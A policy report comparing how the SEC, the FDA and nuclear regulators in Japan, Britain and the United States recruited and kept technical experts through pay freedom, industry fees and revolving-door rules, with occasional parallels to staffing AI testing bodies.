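Congress gave the SEC the same freedom over pay as the banking agencies in a law that took effect in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity* records the government personnel office's objection that separate pay systems make it harder for staff to move between agencies. Pay rose by an average of 14.18% under the new system, according to the FLRA ruling *Securities and Exchange Commission Washington, D.C. and National Treasury Employees Union*. By 2014, some staff in the SEC's three highest ordinary grades had base salaries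 above $157,000, roughly the most anyone on the general scale could earn that year, even with local supplements.

The SEC's executive director told Congress that turnover had fallen to around 6%, a ten-year low, and that the agency had expanded its staff by a third in less than a year. Ruiz (2008) gives no separate figures for lawyers or examiners. The new pay system cannot explain the whole fall in turnover, because most of it came in 2001, before the law, when the SEC had new special pay rates and a falling stock market had made private jobs scarcer. But turnover stayed fairly low after markets recovered, which suggests that the higher pay helped.

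Freedom over pay also created a new problem when the SEC replaced automatic rises with merit-based ones. In 2007 an arbitrator found that the 2003 awards had disadvantaged black employees in many grades and staff aged 40 or over, but found no intentional discrimination.

### Seven people for five investment banks

Better pay did not ensure that the SEC had enough staff where it needed them. In 2004 it began supervising the parent companies of five large investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The banks joined voluntarily and could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The New York Times reported in October 2008 that the SEC, which employed about 3,500 people, had assigned seven to examine the parent companies, whose combined assets exceeded $4 trillion.

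The SEC had also set up an office in 2004 to look for new risks across the markets. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, told Congress in October 2008 that the office had shrunk to one person by February of that year.

After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, Congress increased the SEC's funding by 45% in 2003, and GAO reported that the agency planned to add 842 posts. Ruiz linked the expansion to a new law on corporate accounting. Many of the recruits therefore worked on accounting problems, while few people watched the investment banks' growing holdings of mortgage securities. This gap did not show up in the agency's overall turnover, which was low.

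More examiners might not have been enough. In September 2008 the SEC's inspector general reported that staff had seen several warning signs at Bear Stearns, including its concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the firm reduce the risk. The report also said staff had let the banks' internal auditors carry out checks that the rules assigned to outside auditors. SEC managers disputed many of the report's conclusions. The chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that month, after Bear Stearns had collapsed and Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, and said voluntary regulation had not worked.

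The banking agencies had been free to set higher pay since 1989, but they missed serious dangers too. One of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision, oversaw Washington Mutual, whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

### What cooling-off rules prevent

Cooling-off rules limit what officials can do for a time after leaving government. The main American rule bars senior officials for one year from contacting their former agency to influence it on someone else's behalf. The SEC told its staff that the rule does not stop them from taking a job. A former head of enforcement can join a law firm immediately and, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out, advise its clients behind the scenes. A 2004 law is stricter for senior bank examiners, who cannot, for a year after leaving, accept pay from a bank for which they recently had lead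 responsibility.

These rules can stop an official from using contacts while they are fresh, and the examiners' rule makes it less tempting to please a particular bank. But they do not keep expertise in the agency, which loses the official's knowledge on the day the official leaves, with or without a waiting period.

The one-year rule applies above a certain base salary, so the new pay system brought many more SEC staff under it. The SEC obtained exemptions for them in 2003, arguing that the rule made it harder to recruit and keep staff, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Post-Employment Conflict of Interest Regulations; Exempted Senior Employee Positions* (2014). Ten years later the SEC said it no longer had trouble filling the posts and asked for the exemptions to end, which they did in April 2014. POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes a Revolving Door Rule* reports that an SEC spokesman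 said at least 600 staff might be affected.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used the change to test whether officials care about the rule. In payroll records for 22 million federal employees, it found 33 agencies where unusually many salaries lay just below the threshold. It estimates that 49% of staff in those agencies respond to the rule, giving up about $6,400 in pay to stay below the threshold. At the SEC, salaries clustered there only after the exemptions ended, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

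SEC lawyers above the threshold also enforced more once the rule covered them, which suggests that hopes of a private job had held them back. This seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues, but they measured how severe a case was after the SEC had filed it. Lawyers who hoped to leave might have started fewer cases and fought those harder.

The rule may weaken technical capacity by keeping some of the strongest candidates out of the senior posts it was meant to protect. Staff who ended up just below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached it.

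### Do they put recruits off?

Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, PBS reported. Seru, one of the researchers who studied the bank regulators' CVs, doubts that the revolving door is to blame for weak regulation. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism, but they warn that restrictions on such moves could discourage talented people from becoming examiners. They add that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

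Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate this trade-off with an economic model. Extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because staff can avoid the ban by keeping their salaries below the threshold. The estimates are also averages across the federal government and may understate the effect on specialists in frontier models.

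*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, found that fewer new candidates entered politics in American states that restricted legislators' later work. Legislators are not technical experts, but the finding shows that such rules can affect who chooses public service. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues for rules that vary with the agency and the official's new role. For instance, a ban on lobbying former colleagues would hardly affect an engineer who wants to go back to engineering, but a ban on joining any firm in the industry could leave the same engineer without suitable work.

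Kubic and Toynbee's research suggests that a waiting period might also be useful for people who join the SEC from industry, so that they do not review the clients of their former firms. A large agency can give those files to someone else, but a small AI testing team may have only one person who knows a particular developer's models well, and that person may have just left that developer.

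## The US drug regulator: capacity paid for by industry fees

Higher pay helped the Securities and Exchange Commission keep its staff, but Congress still had to approve its budget every year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States, has a second source of money. Since 1993, drug companies have paid it user fees, which regulators charge firms to fund the work of regulating them. The fees let the FDA hire thousands more people and review drugs much faster. The Trump administration still cut about 3,500 of the agency's staff in 2025, although that round of cuts spared the reviewers.

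### Long waits before 1992

The FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In a 2026 letter, *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the 1992 average at more than 29 months and says other countries approved 70% of new medicines first.

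The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed more reviewers than Congress had funded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017), industry fees were meant to pay for extra staff so that patients could get new drugs sooner and companies could start earning from them sooner.

The FDA had long resisted charging companies fees. In a history of the fees, Woodcock and Junod describe a 1983 study by the agency's planning office, written after a commission on government costs had recommended charging companies. The study repeated doubts the FDA had expressed for at least three decades about whether fees were wise or practical.

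### Money in exchange for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) set up a bargain between the FDA, the companies and Congress. In its present form it works like this:

1. Companies pay two kinds of fee. About 80% of the planned income comes from yearly fees on medicines already on sale, and 20% from fees on new applications.
2. The FDA pools the money and can spend it only on work connected with reviewing drugs. Most of it goes on staff.
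3. The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. The limit is ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, and for most novel drugs the clock starts 60 days after the company applies. No law forces the agency to meet these deadlines.
4. Congress has to keep paying a share. If it pays too little, the FDA loses the right to use the fees.
5. The arrangement expires every five years. The FDA and the industry negotiate new fees and deadlines, the public comments, and Congress decides whether to pass the result into law.

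The funding floor in step 4 has two parts. Congress must give the whole agency at least as much for salaries and expenses as in 1997, adjusted for inflation, and the FDA must spend at least as much of that public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted in the same way. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows how the second part works:

floor for drug reviews = $148.0 million spent in 1997 × inflation factor

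For fiscal 2025, the FDA had to spend at least $287.6 million of public money on drug reviews. It spent $399.0 million, 39% more than required.

The floor prevents Congress from replacing all its own funding with fees. But it rises only with inflation, not with the number or complexity of new drugs, so fees have paid for most of the programme's growth. Fees brought in $329 million in their first five years and $5.3 billion between 2018 and 2022.

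### What the fees paid for

| | Before the fees | Some years later | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to review a new drug | 33 months on average (1991) | 19 months on average (2001) | Median of 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs |
| Fees collected per year | None | About $66 million (average for 1993–1997) | $1.46 billion |
| Full-time staff paid from fees | None | More than 2,000 (2012) | About 4,200 |
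| Fees' share of costs | None | 52% (2012) | 77% |

The 2012 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, which covers that year's renewal of the law. The 52% is a share of the FDA's whole human drugs programme, while the 77% is a share of application review only, so comparing them does not show how fast the share rose. The staff figures convert working hours into full-time jobs and include managers, lawyers and others as well as reviewers.

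The improvement in review times is also a little smaller than it looks, because a few very slow reviews raise an average more than a median. It is still large, and extra staff are the most likely reason for much of it. Reviewing one novel drug takes about 7,850 staff hours, or nearly four people working for a year, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

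### Do fees make the FDA serve the companies?

When Congress passed the law, critics said it made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated. The fee design largely removes the most direct risk, that the FDA would lose income by refusing a drug. A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and the FDA sets its fees each year to raise a target amount from the industry as a whole. The FDA collected yearly fees on 2,781 products in 2025, whereas a fee on frontier AI models would come from only a few developers, so each would matter much more to the regulator's budget.

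The FDA also still quite often turns down applications from the companies that pay its fees. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of the others on the first attempt. The Chamber complains that the agency refuses too many drugs that it later approves.

Fees may have more influence on which work the FDA does first. Companies help choose the deadlines, and managers must report each year on whether they met them. The FDA says these deadlines leave out important parts of the programme's work, including ongoing safety checks on drugs already on sale. An agency short of staff could meet all its deadlines by neglecting that work. However, fees now also pay for much of the FDA's safety monitoring, including about 240 full-time jobs in the drug centre's surveillance office.

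### Approvals just before the deadline

The best-known evidence that the deadlines did harm comes from a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they examined the approval times of all novel drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to see whether they changed after the deadlines began. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline.

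The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs approved since 1993.

According to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, the FDA disputed the findings and prepared a rebuttal. The percentages represent only about 14 drugs in the first group and six in the second, which is one reason for caution. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but small mistakes in the data could change it substantially. If four of the 14 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 5%.

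Difficult applications might also take longer to review and cause more problems later, with or without a deadline. But the drugs approved after the deadline were presumably among the 216 that did better, which makes this explanation less convincing.

The study does not show that reviewers were doing companies a favour, since they could also have met the deadline by refusing the drug. The FDA recently refused linvoseltamab, a blood cancer drug, after exactly eight months, which counted as on time, and approved it at the second attempt. But a reviewer who is still unsure on the last day must choose between refusing a drug that may help patients and approving one that may harm them. Carpenter and colleagues suggested that more staff and less rigid deadlines might allow quick reviews without this problem. Their finding is therefore partly about capacity, since a deadline does more harm when too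 few people are working to meet it.

### Where the cancer-drug reviewers went

For a 2016 study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn and other public sources to follow the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies.

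Prasad argued in The Scientist's *From FDA to Industry* that the prospect of such a job could make reviewers more agreeable. The study found no impropriety, however, and it did not compare how leavers and stayers had treated applications, as the research on patent examiners did. Almost half the group had left the FDA, taking their experience with them, and more than half of those who left went on to work for the industry.

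### Hiring powers and vacancies

Fees could pay for a post, but the FDA still had to fill it under slow federal hiring rules. Citeline's *FDA Workforce Problems Include Long Hiring Cycle, Large Temporary Staff* describes a report that found that hiring took about six months and that eight in ten of the agency's medical officers were temporary or on fixed terms.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the FDA appoint scientific and technical experts without the usual competition and pay them above the normal federal scale, up to the president's salary of $400,000. The agency first used this power to hire managers and executives, partly because many senior staff were close to retirement, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Hiring*.

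The new power seems to have helped. Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025), an independent review that the FDA commissioned, found that hiring had improved and that managers and candidates liked the Cures Act route. It concluded that the FDA could generally attract and keep qualified people, but its data end in January 2025, two months before the mass cuts.

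Even in its better years the FDA filled posts more slowly than it had promised. In the fee agreement for 2023 to 2027, it committed to fill 352 new posts. FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* tracks its progress:

| Fiscal year | Posts due | Filled by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 210 | 151 (72%) |
| 2024 | 79 | 56 (71%) |
| 2025 | 44 | 17 (39%) |
| 2026 | 15 | None by December 2025 |

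The FDA later filled most of the remaining 2023 posts. But some of its "hires" were existing employees who changed jobs, so filling one post may have left another empty. The 2025 figure has a different cause from the earlier shortfalls. The agency made all 17 hires before April and none in the rest of the fiscal year.

### The cuts of April 2025

On 1 April 2025 the administration began laying off about 3,500 FDA employees. *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* (Gaffney, 2025) draws on interviews with six current and former senior policy staff. Drug reviewers kept their jobs, but many of the people who supported them did not. These included policy specialists, who had trained reviewers on unusual topics and helped keep decisions consistent, and staff who had done the administrative work for reviews.

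The FDA also lost much of its senior leadership:

- Patrizia Cavazzoni, director of the drug centre, had left in January.
- Peter Marks, who had long run the centre for vaccines and other biological products, left the week before the layoffs.
- Peter Stein, head of the Office of New Drugs, resigned as they began.
- The administration dismissed the biologics centre's acting director and two of its other senior managers.

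By then, layoffs and resignations had removed about half of the team that negotiated fees with the industry, and the next round of talks was due to start that autumn. Most dismissed staff had access to their computers for only one more day, so they could not hand over unfinished work. Some had planned to propose delaying the talks until the agency had settled down, but lost their jobs first.

The number of reviewers was also at risk, because a hiring freeze prevented the FDA from replacing those who resigned. A separate federal rule allowed only one new employee for every four who left. Reviewers who planned to join a company usually had to stop working on applications that might affect it, so the agency lost some of their work before they left.

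### Which offices lost staff

The FDA's own figures allow a rough comparison between the offices that review drugs and the offices that support those reviewers. The figures measure working time on the drug programme, converted into full-time jobs.

| Office | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change | Share paid from fees, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Drugs (reviews most new drugs) | 1,334 | 1,313 | −2% | 93% |
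| Therapeutic Products (reviews cell and gene therapies) | 267 | 300 | +12% | 83% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations (inspects drug factories) | 155 | 128 | −18% | 30% |
| Executive Programs (supports the drug centre's managers) | 65 | 52 | −21% | 92% |

The programme's total rose from 5,001 to 5,153 despite mass layoffs that year. This may be partly because the count includes paid leave, and therefore any dismissed employees still on the payroll. The fiscal year was also half over when the layoffs began. Both effects would hide some of the losses, and reorganisations may explain some of the changes in individual offices.

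Losing inspectors can delay a drug even if its reviewers finish on time. The Chamber says that problems at factories are a leading cause of refusals and delays, including for drugs with strong trial results.

### Reviews since the cuts

Reviews had not slowed noticeably by 30 September 2025. Median approval times for the fiscal year were 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, almost the same as the year before, even though applications rose from 129 to 157. The FDA was meeting eight of its ten review goals for 2025, compared with all ten for 2024.

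The agency did less well at supporting companies during a drug's development. It scheduled 83% of one common type of meeting within the 60-day limit, against a goal of 90%. But the layoffs may not be the reason, since the agency had also missed seven of its 32 goals for meetings and other procedures in 2024.

These results are an early and incomplete test. A standard review of a novel drug takes about a year, so most decisions on applications that arrived after the layoffs fell in 2026, and the FDA will cover them in its next annual report. Timeliness is also a weak measure of review quality. If reviewers missed more risks because they had fewer experienced colleagues to consult, the evidence would appear only after patients had used the drugs, perhaps for years.

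### Did the fees protect the reviewers?

The pattern of staff losses suggests that the administration spared reviewers because of the work they did, not because companies paid for it. Fees pay for 93% of staff time in the Office of New Drugs, which lost very little of it. The factory inspectors, who depend mostly on public money, lost much more, but the largest loss of the four was in Executive Programs, where fees cover almost as large a share as in New Drugs. The fees may still have influenced the administration's choice indirectly, because missed deadlines would have angered an industry that was paying for punctual reviews.

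The hiring freeze also kept the FDA from filling posts that it had the fee money to fill. The agency ended fiscal 2025 with $414 million in unspent fees, $117 million more than a year earlier, while vacancies among the promised new posts rose from 38 to 58.

The funding floor gives a president or Congress a strong reason not to cut too far. In 2025, the FDA could have cut its public spending on drug reviews by about 28% before losing the use of $1.36 billion in fees. The margin for its medical device fee programme was only about 14% in 2024. Gaffney warned that the layoffs might accidentally push spending below the floor, partly because they had removed many of the people who monitored it. Spending in the drug programme, at least, did not fall below the floor.

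A floor with such a severe penalty is risky, though, because a modest cut in public funding could cost the FDA several times as much in fees. Gaffney suggested giving the agency time to correct a shortfall before it had to refund the fees. The floor also protects only total spending, so the FDA could stay above it while losing every experienced policy specialist, provided it spent enough on other work.

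Fees can also make a regulator a political target. Calley Means, an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited the fees as evidence that industry had corrupted the FDA. An agency funded entirely by Congress would not face that accusation, but it would be more exposed to budget cuts.

### The next fee agreement

Despite losing so many negotiators, the FDA reached a new agreement with the industry for 2028 to 2032. Talks on drug fees usually end in January or February, but these lasted until May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*. The FDA published the proposed terms in August and must send them to Congress by 15 January 2027, as Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains.

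The deal is cheaper and involves less hiring than the previous one. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes this as a first in thirty years. The previous deal paid for a large expansion for cell and gene therapies, but the FDA now plans to maintain its staff in that area instead of adding many more, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

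Some of the terms address weaknesses in the existing system. If inspectors find problems at a factory, the FDA will be able to extend the deadline once, by three months, which might prevent some rushed decisions and unnecessary refusals. Outside assessors will examine why the FDA misses deadlines or refuses drugs that it later approves.

Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the companies also wanted the FDA to use certain reserve funds only for hiring and keeping review staff, and that the agency agreed. This restriction would not exempt reviewers from another hiring freeze.

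Other terms serve the administration's wider economic policy. Companies would pay half the usual application fee if they ran an early trial in the United States, and only American firms would qualify for the small-business waiver. Neither change has much to do with the FDA's ability to judge drugs. Both show that a government, like the industry, can use the renegotiation for its own aims.

Congress has until 30 September 2027 to renew the law. If it misses that date, the FDA can no longer collect the fees that pay for about four-fifths of the programme's staff time. Its available reserve at the end of fiscal 2025 would have covered about eleven and a half weeks of fee-funded work.

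## Nuclear regulators: designs that kept or rebuilt engineering expertise

Industry fees paid for most of the FDA's drug reviewers but did not protect the agency from a federal hiring freeze. Nuclear regulators need engineers who are as scarce as drug reviewers, and three countries have tried other ways of keeping them. Japan replaced its regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and Britain took its inspectors out of the civil service. In the United States, the Navy's reactor programme and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trained engineers and kept them for decades, but the NRC has lost hundreds of people since January 2025.

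### Officials who moved on every few years

Before 2012, Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japanese ministries move most officials to a new post every two or three years, which gives future managers a broad view of government. As a result, many NISA officials left soon after learning the basics of reactor safety. Officials who expected to return to other parts of the ministry also had little reason to obstruct its nuclear plans.

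NISA relied on a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for detailed technical work, so the people who could do the calculations worked in a different organisation from those who made the decisions.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Three of its findings concern what the regulators knew:

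- NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but gave it no specific instructions.
- In the early 1990s a second government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure. It asked the operators to write the explanation of why they need not.
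- NISA learned of measures that American regulators had ordered after the attacks of September 2001 to keep damaged reactors cool. It did not pass them on. The commission thought they might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

More expertise would not have helped with the first of these, because NISA already understood the danger. But the commission also argued that the operators' greater knowledge had led to capture, because the regulators came to depend on the companies they were meant to direct.

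### The rule against going back

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, but five commissioners run it. The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the Diet's consent. Its staff may not transfer to the parts of government that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions in the first five years. The Diet's commission had wanted this "no-return rule" to apply without exception.

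Most of the new authority's first employees came from NISA, so it opened with a new legal position but largely the same expertise. Its expertise changed more in March 2014, when it absorbed JNES and brought several hundred technical staff into the same organisation as the decision-makers.

In November 2024, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected an application to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the first refusal under the rules adopted after Fukushima. The decision required independence and staff who could argue with the owner about geology for years.

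### What the international reviews found

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, sent teams of foreign regulators to examine Japan's nuclear regulation in 2016, 2020 and 2026. In 2016 the IAEA praised the speed of the reform. The team found Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) independent and open but wanted it to strengthen its technical competence before more reactors restarted, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). NucNet reported that the team also urged the NRA to attract more experienced staff.

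Inspection was a particular weakness at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* reported that the United States had about 1,000 inspectors with two years of training, while Japan had 150 who took a two-week course. The IAEA reviewers also found that Japanese inspections were inflexible and that inspectors lacked free access to plants. The NRA said it would seek a change in the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to train in the United States.

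By 2020 the regulator had done much of this. It had secured access rights for inspectors, sent some to the NRC and started new courses, according to JAIF (2020), a Japanese nuclear industry association. The leader of that year's mission said the inspectors had "certainly been well trained". The IAEA (2020) also reported significant progress overall.

These reviews are useful but limited evidence. The host government requests them, a team of about two dozen people stays for one or two weeks, and much of the material it examines comes from the regulator's self-assessment. But the 2016 team was willing to criticise, which makes the later praise more believable. Training and new legal powers also helped improve inspection, so the improvement cannot be credited to the no-return rule alone.

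The IAEA's latest review mission to Japan ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the agency sent its report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The authority reports that the reviewers credited it with clear leadership, but one of their main recommendations was that it draw up a full plan for securing enough competent staff.

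### An authority close to retirement

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's draft staffing strategy, *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定* (2026), contains unusually detailed figures on the ages of the agency's officials. Officials presented the draft to the commissioners on 2 September.

| Group | Staff | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,091 | 46% |
| General technical staff | 634 | 56% |
| Inspection specialists | 178 | 69% |
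| Safety review specialists | 203 | 38% |

The authority loses few staff but struggles to replace them. In fiscal 2025, 46 people left, about 4% of its staff, and 35 of them were 60 or older. From 2023 to 2025, only 16% of its mid-career applicants wanted to work in safety review or inspection, its central tasks. It recruited 18 experienced people for that work in 2014, nine in fiscal 2025 and one so far in fiscal 2026. According to the strategy, the authority may lose specialist knowledge of reactor physics, nuclear fuel and the earthquake resistance of equipment. The generation that worked through the Fukushima accident is also retiring.

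The no-return rule may now be making recruitment harder. An official who joins the NRA from another ministry gives up part of a normal government career, and the NRA's own staff have fewer places to gain outside experience. The IAEA's reviewers asked the government to make it easier for staff to move and for the NRA to hire. The strategy proposes more exchanges with ministries, local government and companies, and says the NRA will protect its independence while examining the problems the rule causes.

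Companies already lend some employees to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. CNIC, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, said in its January 2026 statement *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* that the number on loan had increased significantly since 2012. Some worked in licensing departments and regional offices. Government rules bar them from work that concerns their own employer, and CNIC accepts that they are a small share of the staff. But a rule that stops officials from returning to a ministry does not cover engineers who will return to a reactor operator.

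### Britain's missing inspectors

Inspectors at Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate often stayed for years, but the inspectorate could not pay enough to replace them. It was part of the Health and Safety Executive and followed civil service pay rules. During an earlier dispute, inspectors refused for 18 months to work overtime on a backlog, according to The Independent's *Recruitment crisis leads to nuclear safety fears*.

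In 2007 Prospect, the inspectors' union, said the regulator was 35 inspectors short for its existing work and was keeping people on past the age of 60. Its *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout* cited an official review that found a pay gap of 10% to 12%. The union was arguing for a pay rise, but others soon reached similar conclusions about the shortage.

The government then decided it wanted new nuclear power stations, which the inspectorate would have to assess. *Skills shortage threatens Britain's nuclear drive* (Pagnamenta, 2008) reported that in July 2008 only 16 people were working on approving new reactor designs, a job that needed at least 40. Ministers were considering large pay rises and moving the inspectorate from its base in Bootle, near Liverpool.

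They also asked Tim Stone, a government adviser on nuclear energy, to review the inspectorate. In December 2008 Stone's team found that it had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228. Stone recommended raising starting pay by 25% and giving existing staff a rise, according to Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*. The union Prospect added in *Nuclear inspectors welcome call for pay boost* that 50 inspectors were due to retire within five years.

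| When | People | How the shortage looked |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 150 inspectors | 35 too few for existing work |
| December 2008 | 169 trained inspectors | 59 too few, including for new reactors |
| About 2011 | 220 technical staff | 60% of them over 57 |
| Early 2014 | No comparable total | 40% over 57 |

The last two rows come from Leftly's *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going*. "Technical staff" may cover more people than "inspectors", so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

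### A regulator that sets its own pay

In April 2011 the government turned the inspectorate into the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate agency within the Health and Safety Executive that also took over the regulation of nuclear security and transport. In April 2014 ONR became a public corporation, which the state owns but which employs its own staff and manages its own affairs. It no longer had to follow civil service pay bands, and nuclear operators pay nearly all of its costs.

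The old inspectorate was short of inspectors even though operators already paid for most of its work. It could recover the cost of an inspector but could not offer a salary that would attract one. Freedom to set pay later eased the shortage.

It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new legal status. If the figures in the table are roughly comparable, the number of specialists had already recovered to about 220 three years before ONR became a corporation. By then, Stone's review, the extra attention from ministers and the prospect of work on new reactors had probably helped, and the financial crisis may have made secure public jobs more attractive. The new status may have helped mainly by making the recovery last, since ONR does not need to ask the Treasury for an exception each time industry salaries rise.

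By the early 2020s ONR had more than 600 employees. That total includes administrators and the staff who came with its extra duties, so it does not show how much the number of inspectors had grown. ONR is still far larger than the organisation that had 16 people to assess new reactors.

### Expert and slow

In April 2025 the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review of nuclear regulation, with the aim of speeding up projects without reducing safety. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) blamed overlapping regulators, excessive caution and too much attention to process for raising the cost of nuclear projects and delaying them. He made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to take the lead when several regulators have to approve the same project.

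Much of this criticism concerned bodies other than ONR. For example, environmental rules led to the widely quoted figure of about £700 million for measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset. But some of the criticism applies to nuclear inspectors, who must decide when a further reduction in risk is no longer worth its cost. An expert can always think of another analysis to request, and a regulator that recovers its costs from operators does not pay for the extra work.

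An inexperienced inspector may be just as slow, because it takes knowledge and confidence to accept that a design is safe enough. Hiring more engineers therefore would not necessarily make ONR slower, but it would not correct a cautious culture either.

### How Naval Reactors kept its engineers

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from reactor design to disposal. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer who became an admiral, created it in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. When Rickover retired, President Ronald Reagan set out its structure in an executive order, which Congress later put into law. Several features have helped it to keep expertise:

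- The director personally interviews officers who want to join the programme. Rickover questioned candidates at length, partly to see how they reacted when they did not know an answer.
- Many of its headquarters engineers spend most of their careers there, and decisions about reactors stay with people who have worked on them.
- The director serves an eight-year term, which normally outlasts the president who made the appointment.
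- The director reports to both the Navy and the Energy Department, so neither can easily reduce safety work without the other noticing.
- It has two dedicated laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, which contractors operate. Their scientists can check a shipbuilder's claims or design an alternative.

Six directors served in the 42 years between Rickover's departure and January 2024, an average of seven years each. One left after less than three years to become head of the Navy, so the eight-year term does not guarantee that a director will stay that long. CAISI, by comparison, lost three directors in about 18 months.

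The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. The board that investigated the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* cited Naval Reactors as an example for NASA. The board noted that its managers encouraged dissenting opinions and became suspicious if nobody offered one. Naval Reactors also made better use of the lessons of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster than NASA did, training more than 5,000 people with a case study of it.

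### Why the Navy's example is hard to copy

Naval Reactors designs and buys the equipment it regulates. The Diet's commission condemned a similar mix of duties in Japan, as did the Deepwater Horizon commission at the Minerals Management Service. The Navy has had a better result partly because it is the programme's only customer and its sailors live within metres of the reactor. The admirals who want a submarine delivered on time also have to send a crew to sea in it. By contrast, an oil company or an AI developer can profit from a lenient decision while other people bear much of the risk.

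Secrecy helps Naval Reactors keep its expertise, because much of what its engineers learn is classified and a competing company cannot simply hire them and use it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the programme's claims about itself. Civilian power companies and the NRC do recruit its veterans, so Naval Reactors trains experts for other organisations as well as for itself.

Long careers brought problems too. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting more than $60,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines. Selection and training could also fail. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors after discovering that instructors at a reactor training site had been sharing answers to qualification exams.

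### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors in the United States. Congress created it in 1975 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Five commissioners lead the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Since 1990 the companies it regulates have paid most of its budget through fees, but Congress still decides each year how much it can spend.

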